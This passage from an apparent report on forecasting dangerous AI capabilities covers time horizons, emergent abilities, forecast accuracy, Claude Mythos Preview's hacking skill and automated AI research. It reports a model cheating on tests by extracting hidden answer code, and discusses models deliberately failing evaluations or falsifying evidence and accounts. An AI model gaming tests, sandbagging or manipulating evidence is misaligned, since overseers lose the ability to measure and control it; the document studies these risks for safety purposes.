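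A model succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks as long as its 50% horizon, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker might need only the tasks that a model completes reliably, so the average can understate the danger.

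The estimated rate of growth depends on the period and the tasks. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which it rounds to seven months. The doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. An older, smaller set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so changing the tasks was enough to make progress look faster.

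By mid-2026 METR was running out of long tasks. It considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks took people that long. Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

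In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But METR's update describes AI R&D-relevant capabilities as increasingly hard to measure, so the new tasks do not seem to have solved the measurement problem.

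Outside checks support the growth rate more than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the times people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The check did not vary the tasks or the starting year, which have much larger effects on the doubling time.

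A doubling may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which could have made growth look faster than it was, but growth has been at least as fast since. The horizon rose from about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to a working week by September 2026, which is about 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months.

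### How long a thousandfold rise would take

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its value after time t is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time. To find out when the horizon will reach a target H*, rearrange the formula:

t = d × log₂(H*/H₀)

A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings (log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97). It would lengthen a horizon of 40 hours, one working week, to 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work. The table shows how long this rise takes at different doubling times, and how that time changes if today's horizon is half or twice the estimate.

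| Doubling time | Today's horizon is really 20 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 4 months | 3.7 years | 3.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 7 months | 6.4 years | 5.8 years | 5.2 years |

An error in the estimate of today's horizon moves the forecast date by a fixed amount. If the true horizon is half the estimate, the target is one more doubling away, which adds four months at a four-month doubling time. An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so over about ten doublings, assuming four months when the truth is seven makes the forecast 2.5 years too early. Even the uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon matters less over that many doublings. Its highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or about 4.6 doublings, which is a year and a half at four months each.

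Today's horizon matters more than the growth rate when the target is close. If the target is one doubling away, overestimating today's horizon by a factor of two makes it look as though a model has already reached it. So a developer near a threshold should focus on better tests, while one planning several years ahead should focus mostly on the growth rate.

The growth rate may also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because AI is doing some of the research. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 40.

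### From a time horizon to a dangerous capability

A forecaster who uses time horizons needs a separate argument about which tasks an attacker has to complete, how long they take and how reliably the model must do them, because no time horizon is dangerous in itself. Suppose a novel cyberattack takes 2,000 hours of expert work. A model with a 40-hour horizon would be 5.6 doublings short of that, which is 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

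The forecast is later if the attacker needs the model to succeed 80% of the time. The 80% horizon of recent models is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's ratio of 5.6 adds another 2.5 doublings, which brings the total to 33 months. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the results. If the horizon on messy, defended networks were ten times shorter again, the forecast would be 46 months. All three forecasts use the same trend.

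The forecast could also be too late, because an attacker may be able to split the 2,000 hours into fifty 40-hour parts and check each one before starting the next. A model that succeeds at each part half the time would need about two attempts per part, and could already complete the project. METR excludes tasks that people can easily split up, but real attacks may be easier to split up than the tasks it includes.

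The conversion is even weaker outside software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude in working time across all economically valuable tasks. A software horizon is little help in predicting whether a novice can grow cells, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices showed.

### Do capabilities appear abruptly?

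All these methods would fail if dangerous capabilities appeared without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues made this worry prominent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply above that level.

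Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score a test can create the jump. Suppose that an answer has ten symbols, that a model gets each symbol right with probability p, and that the errors are independent. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of a perfect answer |
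|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, but anyone who saw only the right column would think it had suddenly learned arithmetic. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong symbols instead of wrong answers, the sharp jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic performance largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

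This reply offers only limited reassurance about safety, because an attack often fails if any one step fails, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters. If a model's reliability on each of ten steps went from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 11% to 60%. Potential victims would face that greater risk even if a developer could have predicted it by measuring the steps separately.

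Later work supports much of the reply but not all of it. Ruan and colleagues examined four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction. With data from dozens of models instead of a handful, the apparent jumps turned out to be smooth S-shaped curves, and the researchers could often predict where the steep part would begin using only models that scored slightly above chance. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their training loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

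Changing how a test is scored can't remove every jump in performance, and a smooth curve can still be very steep. The crossing of a threshold remains hardest to forecast when models score zero on all its tests. Testers can improve their chances of detecting early signs of a capability by giving partial credit and running each task many times. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a test with 20 attempts will miss the capability 82% of the time, while a test with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly detect it.

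### Forecasting rare failures

Some dangers depend on how often a model does something it can already do. A developer may test a few thousand prompts before release, while users send billions, so a failure that never appears in testing could happen every day in use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate the probability p that a prompt will produce harmful output, even when p is tiny, rather than recording only whether it did. They can often calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of a harmful answer. They then take the prompts with the highest p and convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). Among these prompts, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest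 p to expect in a much larger sample of prompts.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p for the worst prompt by about the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million chance of producing instructions for a chemical weapon, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 8 to 6, so it shrinks by a quarter each time. After three more tenfold increases it is about 2.5, so the worst of a million prompts has roughly a one in 340 chance.

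Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for samples up to a thousand times larger than the test sample, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power. The method assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts. That assumption fails when attackers search for a weakness, so the forecast is more reliable for accidental failures than for deliberate misuse. The method also applies only to existing models, so it cannot predict when a capability that no model has will appear.

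### Matching the method to the threshold

The best method depends on how the developer has worded the threshold.

| Threshold | Most useful method | What the forecaster still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation above a legal limit | Training plans and growth in computation | Little, since the limit is itself a number of operations |
| Expert-level answers about laboratory problems | Observational scaling | That good answers would help a novice do the work |
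| Automated cyberattacks or AI research | Time horizon | That success on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones |
| Novices making a known weapon | Repeated uplift trials and expert forecasts | That success in a trial would make real attacks more likely |
| Harmful behaviour that is very rare | The method of Jones and colleagues | That real prompts resemble the test prompts |

The Epoch index is most useful as a check on the others. If a forecaster expects a biological capability in 2030 but the index is rising quickly, they should at least explain why biology would lag behind.

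Thresholds for AI research need particular care, because research requires judgement as well as the ability to complete long tasks. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast based only on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore predict the full automation of research too early. It could still be about right for a threshold that requires only faster research, since people can supply the judgement while models do the rest.

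### Reporting a forecast as a distribution

A forecaster should give the probability that a model will cross the threshold by each of several dates, rather than a single date such as "mid-2029". A developer most needs to know the chance that a model will cross the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and can't work that out from a single date.

The 2,000-hour cyberattack at 80% reliability, for example, was about eight doublings away, so a four-month doubling time gives a median forecast of 32 months. If the forecaster is 90% sure that the number of doublings and the doubling time are each right to within a factor of 1.5, the 90% range runs from 18 to 57 months. This assumes that the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

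This range still assumes that the trend continues. Suppose the forecaster gives that a 70% chance, with a 15% chance that growth doubles in speed and a 15% chance that it halves:

| Time from now | Chance of a crossing if the trend continues | Chance allowing for a change of trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 3% |
| 2 years | 20% | 28% |
| 3 years | 63% | 60% |
| 4 years | 88% | 79% |
| 5 years | 96% | 89% |

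The median is 32 months in both columns, but the chance of a crossing within a year is more than ten times higher in the second. A developer that will accept at most a 5% chance of being late has about 18 months to prepare in the first column and 13 in the second. The early tail therefore matters more to this developer than the median, and it depends mostly on the chance of a faster trend, for which there is the least evidence. Progress can be faster than forecast. A forecast made earlier in 2026 had a median of more than 7 minutes by 2028 for the time horizon of models that answer without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this model's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

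As with an estimate of harm, the forecaster should publish the inputs and a prediction that others can check soon. The inputs are the wording of the threshold, the data and starting year used for the trend, the argument that links the trend to the threshold, and the probability that the trend will change.

In the cyberattack example, the forecaster could predict that the 50% horizon will reach about 113 hours within six months. If it reaches 200 hours instead, the forecaster should give more weight to the faster trend and tell the developer straight away, because the time left to build safeguards may be much shorter than planned.

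## How accurate forecasts of dangerous capabilities have been

Enough forecasts of AI progress have now reached their target dates to show how far off they tend to be. Forecasters can make a capability error, which is a mistake about what models will be able to do by a given date, or a harm error, which is a mistake about the damage that follows. A forecaster can be exactly right about the capability and still make a harm error, because the damage also depends on who gets the model, what they do with it and how well their targets defend themselves.

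### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best score any model would have on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with the results. The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

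*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) used a statistical method to forecast January 2026 scores on three of the same benchmarks. It extended the trend in leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, and converted the ratings into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start of the survey | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
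|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

Both forecasts were somewhat too high for fixing software and much too low for hacking. The median respondent expected the Cybench score to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that developers had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench, so low Cybench scores were a poor starting point for a forecast.

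The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when models would reach certain scores, with 95% intervals:

| Score | Central forecast | 95% interval | What happened |
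|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Reached by the end of 2025 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Reached by April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Reached by April 2026 |

All three results are consistent with the intervals, but the RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years, which is too wide to help a developer plan. The Cybench result came at the start of its interval, if not before. The researchers had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because they fitted their curves mostly to models without much reasoning ability.

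Other forecasters overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The best score by then was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and no model had reached 85% by the end of the year.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025. For 2026 she predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a METR time horizon of 24 hours. Progress exceeded both forecasts by November, when the record score was 174 and the longest time horizon was about a working week.

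### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same change for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high. OpenAI later made all three changes.

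A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and a perfect score is 0. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill, but the error on weapons is still useful. A model could receive the high rating either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by enabling someone with basic training to create a known one. Many respondents argued, probably correctly, that novel threats would be too hard for a model, but helping novices was enough to receive the rating.

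However, OpenAI first applied the high rating as a precaution, so the respondents also misjudged what the company would do when it was unsure. A forecaster who wants to know about the capability should ask about a test result, and separately about the company's rating.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available because it was unusually good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

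The improvement was sudden. Given a set of flaws from the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6 but did not predict what the next model could do. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a forecaster who watched only for specialised hacking models would have had no warning.

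Anthropic gave defenders access to the model first, through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Its update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May.

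Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real and 62% were as severe as rated. But the maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many of the rest were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

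In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. That period runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

Some experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises the company for asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), an 11 June review of the public evidence, partly supports this criticism and treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

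For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

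The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. In June, notable organisations published about 1,550, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement, according to Epoch AI (2026). But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this area are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. A fairer test would give old and new models the same code and budget.

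*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, shows that the institute also underestimated the pace. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so three months of new data roughly doubled the one-year forecast. The institute could not tell whether the two models' results were part of a faster trend, because the models completed nearly all of its longest tasks.

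### When the capability comes before the harm

GPT-5.5 was close to the early version of Mythos Preview on hacking tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. One explanation is that tests are easier than real attacks. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms.

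The precautions may also have worked. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a 2025 survey of experts and forecasters about worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that widely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. Restricting access to Mythos Preview made that scenario less likely. A year without such a worm would therefore not show that the experts had overestimated the harm.

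Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score even without such a condition. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether, before 2025, an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack. The users gave it a 1% chance and it did not happen, but it probably would not have happened even if the true chance had been 10%.

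Smaller harms seem to be growing. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 ones. According to the security company Forescout, Google reported in May what it believed was the first real attack to use an AI-generated exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that had used its models maliciously. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

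These figures measure reported activity rather than damage, and reports may have increased partly because more people are looking for AI use in attacks. The figures are enough to reject the claim that no harm followed, but they do not show whether forecasts of catastrophic damage were too high or too low.

### Corrections for future forecasts

The survey gives some idea of how wide a forecaster's ranges should be. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each answer, and across the five benchmarks 81% of these intervals contained the result. They did worse on real-world effects:

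| Question | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

If errors follow a bell curve, an interval that contains the result 58% of the time has to be made about 1.6 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time. For a quantity such as revenue, where errors multiply, a forecaster who would have allowed for a factor of two in either direction should allow for a factor of three. This correction is rough because everyone was predicting the same few outcomes, so a single surprise could make many intervals wrong at once.

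Forecast dates were typically off by several months to a year. Models reached the RE-Bench score about a year before the central forecast and the Cybench score at least eight months before. The *AI 2027* forecast for SWE-bench was at least six months too early. A developer that expects a software or hacking capability in two years should therefore check whether its safeguards could be ready in one. Biology forecasts need a larger margin for error, because most experts in the biological risk survey expected models to match top virologists about five years or more after one did.

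Forecasters were most accurate about benchmarks that had a clear trend and that many developers were already trying to beat. They were less accurate about a neglected benchmark, how much AI would help novices in biology, and commercial growth. Questions about official decisions can also miss relevant events because of their wording. In 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* did not count this as a government restricting a release, because the models had already been released.

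A forecaster can separate errors about capability from errors about harm by giving a probability for each step. For example, a forecaster might estimate a 60% chance that a hacking capability appears within a year, a 50% chance that attackers then get access to it, and a 4% chance that they then cause a billion-dollar disaster. The overall chance is 1.2%. If the capability appears but the developer keeps it from attackers, the year provides evidence about the first two estimates but not the third, so the 4% should not change even though no disaster occurred.

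## How to reason about systems orders of magnitude more capable

A system three orders of magnitude beyond today's would have a thousand times as much of something, but people who discuss such systems often don't say what. A thousandfold increase in training computation would produce a different system from a thousandfold increase in speed or in the number of copies, and each would call for different safeguards.

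### Orders of magnitude of what?

| What rises a thousandfold | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | A run of 10²⁶ operations becomes one of 10²⁹ | How much ability the extra computation adds |
| Training cost | A $300 million run becomes a $300 billion one | Whether anyone would pay for it |
| Speed | A year of continuous thinking takes less than nine hours | Whether the thinking is any better |
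| Number of copies | 1,000 copies work where one did before | Whether they can divide up the work |
| Task length | A 40-hour time horizon becomes 40,000 hours, about 20 years of one person's work | Whether success on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones |

Running more copies of a system is easy to confuse with making it faster, but the two can shorten a project by very different amounts. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours are steps that must be done in sequence. A thousand copies could share the other 900 hours and finish in about 101 hours. One system that worked a thousand times faster would finish in an hour. But if the project included a week-long experiment, both the copies and the faster system would have to wait for it.

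Effective compute is the most useful single measure because it covers both larger training runs and better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gap in effective compute between an old model and a new one as the factor by which the old model's developers would have had to increase their compute to match the new model. The definition assumes that they use only the algorithms of their own time and have about three months to adapt to the larger scale.

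Anthropic illustrates normal progress in its policy with a developer that uses three times as much computation each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the number of years it takes to rise a thousandfold is:

t = log(1,000) / log(g)

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a thousandfold rise takes about 3.1 years. If progress doubled in speed, two years of growth would fit into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold a year (9 × 9) and the same rise would take 1.6 years. Training compute alone, growing threefold a year, would take 6.3 years to rise a thousandfold. A thousandfold increase over today's models could therefore come in 2028 or 2033, depending on which quantity is measured and how fast it grows.

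### Why trends and tests stop being informative

A test that models have nearly mastered cannot show how far beyond it they are. Suppose a model answers 98.2% of questions correctly, and scores follow the S-shaped curve described earlier, with each tenfold increase in effective compute adding 2 to α + βS. The next two models, each with ten times the effective compute of the last, would score 99.8% and 99.97%. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would make about two mistakes and the other two would usually make none, and one error in the answer key would hide the difference.

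Harder tests help only while people can still write and mark them. To measure a time horizon of 40,000 hours in the usual way, METR would need tasks that take a professional 20 years of full-time work.

Much more capable systems may also be dangerous in ways that nobody has tested for. Analysts can base threat models for biological weapons or cyberattacks on past cases, but the Frontier Model Forum describes the risks from autonomous AI as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment. These risks include systems that pursue their own goals or rapidly improve themselves. If existing tests leave out a route to harm, analysts can learn little about it from a low score on those tests.

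The most serious problem is that a capable system could distort the evidence about itself. In an earlier example, a developer thought there was a 20% chance that its model was above a threshold, and a failed test reduced this to about 2%. The failure was informative because a dangerous model would rarely fail. If a dangerous model deliberately failed as often as a harmless one, a failure would leave the chance at 20%. If it failed every time while harmless models failed 60% of the time, a failure would raise the chance to 29%.

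Anthropic expects this problem to get worse as AI takes over more of its research. It warns in its policy that AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while also being good at deception, so assessors should consider whether someone or something has manipulated the key evidence. A developer can depend less on the system under test by having people, or older models it trusts more, write the tests and check a random sample of the results.

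### What assessors can still use

In a conditional scenario, analysts assume a capability has arrived, without predicting when it will, and work out what would follow. Suppose a developer's models let it make a year's normal progress every month. Effective compute would then grow ninefold a month, or about 530,000-fold between six-monthly tests. To keep growth between tests to threefold, the developer would have to test every two weeks. It would also have to finish each round in days, because a month-long round would produce results for a model already a year of normal progress out of date. The developer would therefore need continuous testing, or an agreed limit on how fast it trains new models, before such a speed-up begins.

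Scenarios can also mislead, because vivid detail makes a story more convincing while making it less likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has only a 17% chance. An assessor should use scenarios to identify what preparations they would require, and estimate the likelihood of each scenario separately.

Some limits do not depend on intelligence. A weapons programme needs materials, equipment and time for experiments, however clever its adviser is. If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

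1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project needs 20 weeks of design and 30 weeks of waiting for deliveries and laboratory results. If AI did the design work a thousand times faster, the project would take just over 30 weeks instead of 50, making it only 1.7 times as fast overall. Authorities would still have time to notice suspicious purchases, and checks on suppliers would work however capable the model was.

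But the limit applies only to this way of reaching the goal. A better designer might need only half the experiments, which would cut the project to 15 weeks, or might find a method that uses ordinary materials. Physical limits also constrain cyberattacks much less, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and a connection. An assessor who relies on a physical limit should therefore ask specialists how someone might get around it.

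Historical reference classes are groups of similar past cases that show what usually happened. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses software engineering to predict the effects of automating AI research. He writes that a year ago, many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. Narayanan concludes that we should by default expect a similar result in AI research, with no sudden jump as automation approaches 100%.

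The weakness of this method is that its forecast depends on the choice of cases. AI research could differ from other software work because it produces systems that are better at research. Forecasters who choose earlier jumps in AI ability as their reference class will expect faster change than those who choose office software. An assessor should try at least two classes and explain why one fits better.

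A worst-case bound is the most damage a system could do with the access it has, regardless of what it is likely to do. Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments of up to $10,000 a day and checks the accounts every week. The company can lose at most $70,000 before it notices, whether the agent is slightly unreliable or a brilliant thief. This limit doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, but it does grow with the number of copies, reaching $70 million for 1,000 copies.

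This bound holds only if the agent cannot raise its own limit, falsify the accounts or talk an employee into helping. A much more capable system would be better at all three, so the controls have to be independent of anything it can change and anyone it can persuade. Bounds therefore work best for narrow tasks. For a system that writes most of a company's software, the worst case may be so bad that the bound gives no guidance.

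### The threshold for automated AI research

Several frameworks give AI research its own threshold because a model's ability to do it affects how quickly models reach every other threshold. If AI speeds up AI research, the better models that result could speed it up further. In the complete form of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as neither here yet nor inevitable.

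Anthropic's threshold covers AI that could take over all the work of the best large research groups, or greatly speed it up, in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company tests only AI research, which is easier to assess and could quickly bring about the other dangers. A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways:

- **Substitution:** Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
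- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. Anthropic must also think it plausible that the doubling does not come mainly from more staff or computing power, and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

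The acceleration criterion is a better early warning than the substitution criterion, because research could speed up a great deal while people still do essential parts of it. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking substantial acceleration short of full automation. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a small staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show it.

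By August the result was much closer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. A confidential version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

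### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's data on test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

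Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The table applies them to Anthropic's illustration of ninefold growth, assuming that effective compute speeds up as much as the index and that the new rate then stays constant.

| Speed of progress compared with before | Basis | Time for effective compute to rise a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No acceleration | 3.1 years |
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 years |
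| 1.4 | Models from all developers included | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 1.7 years |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 years |

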